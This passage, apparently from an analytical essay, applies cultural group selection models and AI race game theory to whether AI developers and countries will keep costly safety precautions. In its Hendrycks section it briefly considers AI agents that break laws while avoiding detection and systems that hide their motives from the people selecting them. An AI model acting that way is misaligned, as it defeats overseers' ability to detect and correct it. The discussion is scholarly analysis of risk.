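In this table, c is the cost of keeping the norm, k is the cost of punishing, p is the harm of being punished, and z is the share of punishers in the group. A member does better by keeping the norm when pz is greater than c. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.8, this happens once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group.

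Anyone who keeps the norm always loses c, but a punisher's extra loss depends on how many violators there are to punish. If k is also 0.8, a punisher loses an extra 0.4 when half the group breaks the norm but only 0.008 when 1% does. When punishment succeeds, few people break the norm, so second-order free riders have only a small advantage over punishers and take a long time to replace them.

Conflict between groups can make up for this slow loss. In the model, groups occasionally fight, the group with more cooperators tends to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. Groups with many punishers have more cooperators, so they lose less often. Conformity can also make up for the loss. With β = 0.5, as before, conformity of D = 0.02 is much too weak to protect a norm that costs 0.1, but it can protect punishing at a cost of 0.008, as long as about 60% of the group already punishes.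 Joseph Henrich and Boyd made this argument in 2001.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the 2003 result depended on an artificial assumption that anyone who copied a punisher automatically copied cooperation too. Boyd and colleagues reran the model with 128 groups of 128 people, who learned the two habits from different individuals. With strong learning and frequent conflict, about 90% cooperated and 40% punished. With weak learning and a tenth as much conflict, only about 30% cooperated and almost nobody punished. Because both settings changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning alone.

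Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel cultural evolution*, conclude that enforcement can evolve where the underlying sacrifice could not, because punishing violators is often a small burden compared with what the group gains. This holds only once most people comply, since a lone punisher among many violators bears the full burden. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, address this problem by letting punishers signal their willingness first and act only if enough others join them. Sharing the work reduces the burden on each punisher, so a small number of willing punishers can get the practice started.

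Experiments support parts of this account. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans 2012), people played a cooperation game either in a single group or in a group competing with another. Competition increased punishment of free riders but not of cooperators, because players in competing groups tied their own punishing more closely to how much they expected others to punish. This suggests that rivalry with outsiders strengthens enforcement only where people already expect their fellow members to enforce.

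Expressing disapproval takes fewer resources than imposing penalties, but it seems to be less effective. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports this finding and reviews evidence that punishment leaves groups worse off at first and that they need many rounds of interaction to make up the loss. A group that expects to break up soon therefore has little reason to start punishing.

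### How different are cultural groups?

The condition bF > c shows roughly how much variation a norm needs if it does not enforce itself. The benefit to the group must be more than 100 times the private cost when F is 0.01, but only more than 10 times when F is 0.1.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries, using World Values Survey answers to measure cultural differences and existing genetic data to measure genetic ones. Even their lower estimate of cultural F was more than ten times the genetic F. Later studies using the same survey found a cultural F of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and up to 0.12 between regions of a single country.

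Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied groups that have actually competed, often violently. They interviewed 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Cultural F between the peoples was again about ten times the relevant genetic figures. People were also more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose norms were closer to their own. Cultural group selection predicts this, because it should favour cooperation among those who share norms. But groups with similar norms may also have traded or intermarried more, which could also explain their willingness to cooperate.

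*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson et al., 2016) contains the broadest collection of evidence. It calculates F from dozens of opinion surveys, and the result varies widely between questions. F was 0.612 for Saudi and Lebanese views on the political role of clergy, but 0.016 for the views of Democrats and Republicans in the US state of Georgia on government involvement in health care. The benefit would have to be about 1.6 times the cost in the first case and more than 60 times the cost in the second. It therefore makes little sense to ask how culturally different two groups are without specifying a practice.

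Some of the high values are also unsurprising, because they compare groups that people join for their opinions. An F of 0.421, for example, comes from comparing strong supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, with people who did not support it at all. All of these figures measure what people told interviewers, which may differ from what they do when following a norm puts them at a disadvantage.

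### Is it really selection between groups?

In one of several commentaries published with the review, Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp agreed that cultural group selection is plausible but said that nobody had shown it acting on any particular trait. Drawing on Okasha's point about causes, they warned that a group's success may only reflect the success of its individual members. Showing selection between groups would require cases where the group's fate determines the individual's, as when a warship sinks with everyone aboard. They also doubted that some famous cultural differences are really cultural. Violent defence of honour in the American South is a standard example of an inherited norm, but they cited evidence that income inequality fully accounts for the difference in homicide rates between North and South.

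The Turkana are a better case for the theory. Sarah Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that an average cattle raid brings together 315 men, most of them not close relatives, without a chief's command. The raiders bear the danger, while those who stay home share much of the gain. Peers punish men who desert or hang back. The Turkana approve of raids on other peoples but condemn raids on other Turkana, even when such a raid would benefit their own territory. The norm's boundary matches that of the group that fights together, as the theory predicts, although this does not prove that past conflicts created the norm.

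In another commentary, Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand accept cultural evolution but see no need for selection between groups. They argue that people learn habits that benefit them in daily life, where reciprocity and reputation reward cooperation, and carry those habits into situations where they bring no benefit. The commentators think self-interest can produce institutions too. If members vote on how much everyone must contribute, and the median vote binds them all, a selfish person would vote for a high contribution, because nobody can free-ride and everyone gains. This is a serious alternative, and it suits groups whose members can make binding agreements.

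Richerson and colleagues accept that reciprocity and reputation matter, but argue that these forces can support many different norms, including bad ones, and so cannot explain why beneficial norms should be common. They also argue that reciprocity between pairs of people becomes difficult to sustain in a raiding party of hundreds. The first argument seems stronger, but Amir and colleagues' explanation could still apply wherever people can see which rules would benefit them and vote for those rules directly.

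In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, the economist Jason Collins questions whether the fast route is group selection at all. He argues that if people copy a practice from a successful neighbour and it catches on, it must benefit the individuals who adopt it. This is true once most of the group has adopted the norm and enforcement leaves people better off following it than breaking it. Before that tipping point, early adopters do worse than the people around them, and the norm spreads only because its followers in the next group are visibly richer. Whether to call this group selection is partly a matter of terminology, but the two stages need different conditions.

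Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila tested the theory against their fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico. They found that people cooperate mainly within small circles of trust, not equally with everyone who shares their culture. They also argued that, under the theory, competition should eventually make a region uniform, yet in both places several peoples have long lived side by side and kept their identities, although some are better off than others. Advocates can reply that the forces keeping groups different also slow the spread of norms, and that replacement takes centuries anyway. But the theory then fits both the spread of a norm and its failure to spread, so it is difficult to refute without measuring those forces in each case.

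The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more basic objection in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. In natural selection, random variants make copies of themselves, and success means leaving more copies. A society that grows rich or conquers its neighbours has not reproduced in this sense, and people often designed its institutions for a purpose. Pinker also argues that what looks like sacrifice for the group may be coercion, with leaders sending others to fight for their own benefit as rulers, and that kinship and reciprocity explain most real generosity.

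Defenders answer, as Lewontin did, that cultural inheritance can serve as well as genetic inheritance. They point to societies that inherit institutions much as they inherit languages. Among speakers of Austronesian languages in the Pacific and Southeast Asia, for example, political organisation has mostly changed in small steps from ancestral forms. Design remains a problem for the theory, because the more leaders can foresee the results of a rule, the less selection has to explain. Pinker's point about power also holds even if the rest of the theory is right. Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, so a norm may last for generations because it serves those who enforce it, and its survival doesn't prove that it benefits the group.

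### Conditions for persistence and erosion

The first four conditions below determine whether a norm lasts inside a group, and the last two determine whether it can also spread to other groups.

| | Norm persists or spreads | Norm erodes or stays local |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and mixing | Newcomers take up local practice quickly | Newcomers arrive faster than they learn |
| Share who comply | Above the tipping point | Below it |
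| Enforcement | Violators lose more than the precaution costs | Violators go unnoticed or hear only complaints |
| Cost of enforcing | Violations are rare, or many people share the work | Violations are common and each punisher acts alone |
| Success of careful groups | They outlast others, or neighbours can see that they do better | The benefit is invisible or goes to outsiders |
| Number of groups and time | Many groups, with time for repeated competition | A few groups, where luck can decide the outcome |

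## Do AI companies and nations meet the conditions?

Selection between groups works best when there are many small groups, but AI development has a few large ones. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and perhaps five of them compete to build the strongest models. Two countries, the United States and China, build most of the strongest models.

### Few groups and a lot of luck

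Suppose careful companies grow 10 percentage points a year faster than careless ones on average, and luck typically moves each company's growth by 50 points up or down (one standard deviation). Fifty points is a modest estimate for the AI industry, where Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold in a year. With 300 careful and 300 careless companies, the careful group's average growth would be higher in more than 99% of years. With three of each, it would be higher in only about 60% of years, and over five years the careful group would still fall behind almost 30% of the time.

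The economist Robin Hanson is pessimistic about whole societies because he thinks selection among them is weak. *Our Big Oops* argues that cultures stay fit to survive only if variety and selection are strong compared with the rate of environmental change and with cultural drift, meaning changes in norms that have little to do with what helps a culture survive. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced any that went wrong. Today, in Hanson's view, a single worldwide elite culture dominates, and cultures hardly ever die.

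Hanson exempts technology and business practices, because a single company can vary them and the better versions spread quickly. Safety norms only partly qualify, because a company can change its own testing schedule but not what its rivals expect of one another.

Weak selection can, however, help safety, because a precaution that competition penalises lasts longer when competition is weaker. Hanson regrets weak selection because strong selection keeps cultures able to survive, but cultures that can survive may still harm others.

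### Differences, copying and failure

Selection between groups requires that the groups differ. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* measures this among California winegrowers by calculating F, the share of variation that lies between groups, for 44 practices in three regions. A similar calculation for AI developers would need data on what individual teams do, whereas METR's comparison covers only written policies. Its counts still show where selection could have more effect. The Price equation multiplies the effect of selection by the total variance, which is small when almost everyone does the same thing. Eleven of the twelve companies had measures to secure model weights, a variance of 0.08, while eight had conditions for halting development, a variance of 0.22. The same selection pressure would therefore change the share of companies with halting conditions almost three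 times as fast as the share with security measures.

New companies can create differences between developers when like-minded people leave together, as the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI. Suppose a company has 100 employees, half of them careful, and 30 leave to start another, 24 of them careful. Careful employees then make up 80% of the new company and 37% of the old one, so F rises from zero to 0.15. If the 30 had left at random, F would be only about 0.01. The split doesn't make anyone more careful, though, and it leaves the old company with a smaller share of careful employees than before.

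For selection to work, practices must also stay with the company. Harré compares a company's routines to genes but notes that they pass between organisations as well as from one generation to the next. Employees who change jobs take some routines with them, which makes companies more alike unless newcomers quickly adopt local habits. Companies that mix freely behave like a single population. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, changing how people learned in such a population affected only how quickly the practice that harms the group took over.

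Companies can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* uses the example of radio antennas, which neighbouring lobster crews can see and imitate. Nobody outside a crew sees a good bookkeeping system, so it may spread only if crews without one tend to fail. Similarly, AI companies can copy a rival's published safety framework without giving their own safety teams the power to stop a launch, because that power, like bookkeeping, is largely hidden from outsiders. Shortcuts can also spread by copying. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares such spread to a virus, because a practice can catch on without benefiting those who adopt it.

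Practices that rivals can't see spread only when companies fail, and the leading AI developers are growing. Companies in general fail often. In *romantic decay as cultural drift*, Hanson writes that most die within about five years, and that the biggest stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for only about 20. Chief executives try to repair bad cultures with programmes that take about five years and fail about two-thirds of the time. Hanson concludes that company culture improves on average only because bad companies die and new ones copy better cultures. A reader's comment on a related essay, *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, gives a simpler explanation, that companies drop out of the index because the luck that got them in runs out. That seems plausible, and if it is right, many failures are weak evidence of a bad culture.

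A company's culture may survive even when the company fails. *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018), a blog essay, argues that people reproduce the company cultures they are used to, including faults they never noticed, so a bad culture can spread even as it destroys the companies that have it. The culture of the Mae Enga likewise outlived their defeated clans.

A higher failure rate might not help either. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulates small Stone Age groups with cultural traits that make no difference to survival. Frequent extinction made the groups more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on later.

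### Is there enough time?

Selection through growth alone is slow. Suppose the yearly growth factor of careful companies is a tenth lower than that of careless ones. The ratio of careful to careless business then falls by a tenth each year, and careful companies take about 42 years to go from 90% of the business to 10%. Even if careful companies double each year while careless ones triple, this takes about 11 years. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, so growth alone has had little time to shift these shares.

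Practices also have to stay the same long enough for selection to act on them. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* estimates that eleven cultural traits changed about three times each, on average, in 10,000 years, and that the most stable ones, such as shamanism, changed about once. By contrast, Anthropic's scaling policy went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in about three years. A company whose policy changes this often may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the version in force.

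Copying and deliberate decisions must therefore explain most of what has happened to safety norms so far. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* treats copying as something people decide to do, not as natural selection acting on groups. Such decisions can change an industry in a few years.

### Do countries fit any better?

Countries almost never disappear, and only two matter much here, so luck is an even bigger problem than it is among companies. The differences between countries may also be too small to sustain care. In international surveys, F between countries is typically between 0.1 and 0.2. If developers' habits differ by a similar amount, and the group benefit b is 0.4 and the private cost c is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, then bF is at most 0.08. This is less than c, so care declines. Developers may well differ less between countries than the general public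 does, because they read the same research and watch one another's products.

Governments can increase the difference by passing laws. If one country requires all its developers to take a precaution and no developer in the other takes it, F is 1. The condition then becomes b > c, which is much easier to meet. But this assumes that the whole benefit stays in the country that requires the precaution.

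### How much of the benefit stays with the group?

For AI safety, that assumption is usually wrong. The extension of Beheim and Bell's model below is an original illustration, not a published result. Let θ be the retained benefit, the fraction that only the paying group receives. The rest is spread evenly over everyone in the population, including rivals. A member's growth factor becomes:

w = 1 + θb p_k + (1 − θ)b p̄ − c x

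As before, p_k is the careful share of group k, p̄ is the careful share of the population, and x is 1 for a careful member and 0 for a careless one. The term (1 − θ)b p̄ speeds up every member's growth equally, so it gives careful groups no advantage. If this part of the benefit goes to the general public instead of competitors, the term disappears and the condition below stays the same.

The growth of group k now depends on its careful share through (θb − c)p_k. The between-group term of the Price equation is therefore (θb − c)V_B, where V_B is the variance between groups. Inside each group, careful members still grow by c less than careless ones, so the within-group term is −cV_W, where V_W is the average variance within groups. Since V_B = FV and V_B + V_W = V, adding the terms gives:

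w̄Δp̄ = (θb − c)V_B − cV_W = V(θbF − c)

Care therefore spreads only if θbF > c. In the earlier example with two groups, 80% and 20% careful, b was 0.4, c was 0.1 and F was 0.36, so θ must exceed about 0.69. The overall careful share rises from 50% to 51.0% in one round if the whole benefit stays with the group, but falls to 49.4% if only half of it stays, even though care produces the same total benefit in both cases.

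The groups in this example could be companies, and the members could be their teams. Managers can then raise F by imposing a precaution on every team. If each company is entirely careful or entirely careless, F is 1 and θ only has to exceed 0.25. Above that threshold, the precaution earns the company more than it costs, so the company no longer sacrifices anything by being careful. A government can likewise impose the precaution on a whole country by law. But this authority over members only raises F and doesn't by itself change who benefits.

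A precaution against a worldwide catastrophe has a θ near zero at both levels. A careful company's precaution protects its careless rivals too, and they avoid the cost. Competition between companies therefore erodes the precaution, just as competition within them does. Only humanity as a whole keeps the full benefit, and it has no rival group to outcompete.

A precaution that protects a company's own customers can have a high θ. If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client may sue or move to a competitor. Airlines face similar pressure. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

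### The four precautions, sorted by retained benefit

The rankings below run from highest to lowest θ. They are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Precaution | Benefit the company keeps | Benefit the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | High: it keeps an expensive product and its lead | Higher still: its whole industry and its armed forces keep the lead |
| Testing before release | High for faults that hurt customers, near zero for help with biological weapons | High for attacks on its own networks, low for a pandemic |
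| Holding back a model that fails | Depends on the danger in the same way, but some of the benefit is harder to see | Depends on the danger in the same way |
| Publishing risk findings | Low: rivals learn for free, though the company may earn trust | Low to moderate: foreign developers can read them too |

Competition gives the most support to protecting model weights, although a company still has little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall on others. Its effect on testing depends on what the tests are for. Competition would reward a company for testing thoroughly for errors in customers' work, but also for doing little to find out whether its model could help a terrorist. An observer who sees the total testing budget grow could easily miss the neglect of the second kind of testing.

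Holding back a model is harder to sustain than testing it, because the developer gives up more (c is higher). With b = 0.4 and a policy that applies to the whole company, θ must exceed 0.25 when c is 0.1, but 0.75 when c is 0.3. A norm of testing could therefore survive while the norm of acting on bad results disappears.

Keeping a model obedient is also in its owner's interest. Boudry (2025) argues that even rival nations want powerful AI systems that follow orders, not ones that could turn against their makers. They are therefore unlikely to neglect control entirely. But if a loss of control would harm the whole world, the country that prevents it gets only a small part of the benefit, so it may still do too little.

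### Is selection the right way to think about this?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems themselves meet Lewontin's three conditions: they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and people adopt some more than others. He also argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. For example, an AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. A company using the less restricted agent may make more money, and competitors may copy its choice.

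Hendrycks thinks competition has already reduced safety. Older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, but developers replaced them with neural networks, which perform better and are much harder to understand. This example shows developers giving up transparency for better performance, but it doesn't show selfish behaviour evolving. Hendrycks also doubts that group selection would help people, because AI-only groups might outcompete groups that include both AI systems and people, and competition between groups tends to produce kindness within them and hostility between them.

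The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that it matters who does the selecting. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have made many of them gentle by not breeding the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction and feral when it has escaped that control. Current AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release, and those people generally want helpful systems. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

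Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argued that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure often choose what keeps them in business rather than what they prefer, so their choices may have the same effect as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept part of this argument. They agree that a market can produce results nobody intended, and that AI systems copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be dangerous. They also stress that domesticated does not mean safe, because some breeders want fighting dogs.

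Boudry and Friederich's reply seems stronger than Hendrycks's argument that ordinary market competition will give AI systems a drive for power. Developers try to remove deception and disobedience, so Hendrycks would need to show that these traits still gain an advantage generation after generation. But the reply depends on developers noticing these traits. Although Boudry and Friederich recognise that a system that understands how people select it could hide its motives, they answer that it would already have to be selfish to do so. Their answer weakens the evolutionary argument but does not make such a system any less dangerous.

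The dispute settles much less about how companies will behave. A company could produce perfectly obedient AI systems and still skip the tests that would reveal how criminals might use them. Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to compromise safety and release untested products. AI agents could also become more selfish while every company kept its testing norms, if the tests could not detect the change.

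Companies are also less domesticated than the AI systems they build, because nobody controls which companies people found or which practices they copy. Investors, customers and regulators influence which companies grow, but they can favour only what they want and can see. For example, customers who want a capable model and cannot tell how carefully its developer tested for biological risks will reward capability.

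Hendrycks says that to dismiss natural selection as weak, someone would have to show that adaptation is slow, that there are few different agents and that there is little competition. Hendrycks's lecture slides also tie the strength of selection to competition and variation. AI agents could exist in huge numbers and change quickly, but there are only a few frontier developers, so selection among them has little variation to act on even if competition is fierce. The point about constrained choices may still apply better to companies than to AI systems, because a manager who keeps a costly precaution must answer for lost business immediately.

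### How foresight can save a norm or end it

Selection can favour a precaution against an accident only after accidents have harmed some companies that lacked it. Suppose five careless companies each have a 1% chance per year of a ruinous accident. The chance that none of them has one in three years is 86%, and until one does, all five look better run than their careful rivals. Managers, however, can act on the danger before it harms any company.

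Managers may also care how well their company does in absolute terms, while selection depends only on whether it does better than others. Suppose three equal companies can take a precaution with θ = 0, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. If all three are careful, each grows by a factor of 1.30. If one stops, it grows by a factor of 1.27 and the others by 1.17. The careless company gains on its rivals but grows less than it would have if it had stayed careful. A manager who wants the company to grow would therefore keep the precaution, although one who mainly wants to win would drop it.

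With five companies, the one that drops the precaution grows by 1.32, so even a manager who cares only about growth would now drop it. Having few companies therefore makes selection less reliable, but it can make voluntary restraint easier because each company bears a noticeable share of the damage it causes. Restraint becomes easier only if the companies themselves lose a lot when things go wrong. If most of the damage falls on the public, even three companies may be too many.

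Foresight also allows managers to support a binding rule. All five companies would rather grow by 1.30 under a rule that everyone must follow than by 1.00 with no precautions, even though each would like to be the only exception. Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand made the same argument about people voting on contributions. People who understand the problem can agree on a rule for the whole world, which selection between groups can't produce.

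The same ability to look ahead can end a norm much faster than selection would. In the Stag Hunt, someone who thinks 60% of others will hunt stag expects a payoff of 3 from joining them, which beats the certain 2 from hunting hare. If that estimate falls to 30%, the expected payoff falls to 1.5, and hare is the better choice. Even a false rumour that rivals are about to cut their testing could persuade every company to cut its own. Hendrycks's warning that competition erodes safety could have this effect on managers who believe it and see no way to coordinate.

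The order of events can help distinguish foresight from selection. If selection is eroding a safety norm, careful companies should lose ground before others abandon it. If managers are acting on forecasts, companies may abandon the norm while the careful ones are still doing well.

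## What do models and experiments on AI races predict?

In an early and much-cited model of AI races, teams work out their best choice in advance, while in a later family of models, developers copy whoever earns more. Neither approach divides developers into groups, so selection between groups cannot preserve a costly precaution, and its survival depends on how it affects the developer that takes it.

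### Teams that look ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

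The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the most skilled team possible leads the least skilled by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

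Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the team gains seε/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which loses it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when:

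s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e).

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the extra danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. The further ahead the leader is, the more safety it chooses. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks.

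The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model, but the other two patterns have exceptions. More information can reduce the risk. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% for two teams that know everything and 56% for two that know only their own capability. More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

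The result about knowledge concerns rivals' capabilities, not their precautions, so it seems to count only against openness about capabilities. Developers could publish their safety tests without revealing how close they are to a breakthrough, although in practice a report on dangerous capabilities often reveals that too. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They suggest lowering enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims.

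### Developers that copy whoever is winning

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that imitate each other instead of planning ahead. They race in pairs, and those with low payoffs tend to copy those with higher ones. The letters b, c and s have new meanings here. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two also split an income b each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever first completes W steps wins a prize B. A developer that never takes precautions loses everything with probability p_r.

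In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, so b and c hardly affect the result. The paper's main example has a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, an income of 4 and a cost of 1. The average payoffs per round are then approximately as follows, in units of B/(2W):

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

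Two safe developers tie and split the prize. An unsafe developer that races against a safe one wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, unless a disaster occurs.

Two thresholds follow. Developers as a whole are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety in the long run if safe developers do better when half the population is safe. Adding up each row gives 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or:

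p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 = 33% and 1 − 1/4.5 = 78%.

| Disaster risk for a careless developer | Better for developers as a whole | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Speed |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety |

The paper calls the middle row the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60%, for example, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 0.6 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.2, so each developer has an incentive to abandon safety.

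Prospects for safety are slightly better near the top of the dilemma zone. At a risk of 70%, a lone unsafe developer among safe ones gets a payoff of only 0.9, so an all-safe population can resist it. With the same payoffs, the tipping point is at about 82% safe developers, so a norm that almost everyone already follows could last for some time. The 78% risk threshold applies to the very long run, in which random changes of behaviour eventually carry the population past any tipping point.

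Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers that start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. By the time they respond to a careless rival, it is already ahead, and both then move at the same speed. The rival therefore wins the prize, and the thresholds don't change.

More competitors make the problem worse, because a larger field is more likely to include a careless developer, and a single one can take the prize from all the others. With N developers in each race, the lower threshold is still 33%, but the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N H_N s), where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 88% with three developers and 94% with five.

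In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, so speed matters much less and the chance of getting caught matters much more. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, safe developers beat unsafe ones at any level of disaster risk if customers discover half of all unsafe work and refuse to buy it. In a short race, the same rate of discovery changes almost nothing, because a developer caught cutting corners loses some current income but can still win the prize. Losing income in later rounds as well does not change the outcome. If frontier developers see themselves as close to a decisive lead, fines or lost sales that are large relative to this year's revenue may not deter them.

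### Better for whom?

In the model, speed is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%. This result needs careful interpretation because it implies that nearly a one-in-three chance of disaster can be acceptable.

Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much, as if the developers could immediately start another race. If the developers valued the prize equally whenever it came, two unsafe developers would together gain nothing from speed, and both would be better off if both were safe, at any level of risk.

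The other is that "everyone" means only the developers. If an unsafe race also carries the same probability p_r of a disaster whose harm to outsiders is nine times the value of the prize, and we count that harm, safety is better overall when the risk is above about 3%, one-tenth of the original threshold. The upper threshold stays at 78%, because the developers don't bear the outsiders' losses. The dilemma zone then runs from about 3% to 78%, and the zone in which haste is harmless almost disappears.

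### Penalties, rewards and unequal networks

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models an AI race in which careful developers can respond to what others do. A punisher slows both itself and a rival that skipped precautions in the previous round, for instance by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it.

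If the punisher and its rival lose the same amount of speed, the threshold above which punishers beat careless developers becomes 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r is the number of rounds that the slowed race takes. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, a punisher that halves its rival's speed lowers the threshold from 78% to about 67%. A punisher that stops its rival lowers it to 33%, which removes the dilemma zone, even though neither can then finish the race. Punishment can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as its rival, whereas most models of cooperation require punishment to harm the punisher less than the punished.

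The same penalties do harm, by the paper's measure, when the risk is below 33%. If punishment is very effective and comes at little loss to the punisher, it suppresses fast development that would have left developers better off on average. The paper calls this over-regulation. The warning applies over a narrower range if harm to outsiders is also counted.

Rewards avoid this problem. In the model, a rewarder speeds up other safe developers, for example by lending staff or sharing knowledge, and loses some speed itself. If two rewarders each gain one more unit of speed from the other than they give up, the threshold for beating careless developers falls from 78% to about 56%. But rewarders stay rare because safe developers that accept help without giving any do better. This is second-order free riding again, this time over help rather than punishment. Rewarders still have some effect because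 they can displace careless developers before ordinary safe developers displace the rewarders.

Penalties reduce careless development more than rewards do in most of the dilemma zone. Rewards do better only when they take a lot from the giver but benefit the recipient much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties are better once the danger is clearly high.

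A compromise is to punish only developers that break a promise. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that penalties restricted to developers that had made a voluntary commitment greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without discouraging speed where speed was better for developers. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, adds that companies must be free to stay out of the agreement without suffering for it. Under this scheme, regulators would not need to estimate the risk, for which data are usually lacking early on. But a developer that intends to cut corners can also stay out, so the scheme depends on developers gaining something by signing.

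All these models let any developer compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. Giving developers four neighbours each changes very little. Unsafe development becomes much less common when a few developers, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. In short races, hubs tend to choose safety, and their neighbours copy them. Making the most connected developers always choose safety spreads it further, and slows other developers only a little when the risk is low.

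This result depends on adding up each developer's payoffs from all its races, so that hubs earn far more than others and attract more imitators. Dividing each developer's payoffs by its number of connections almost eliminated the advantage. It is also unclear which developers would be hubs in frontier AI, where a handful of leading companies all compete directly with one another. That looks more like the fully connected case, in which safety does worse. A few prominent developers might still influence the many smaller companies that watch them.

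### People playing the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person acting as a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

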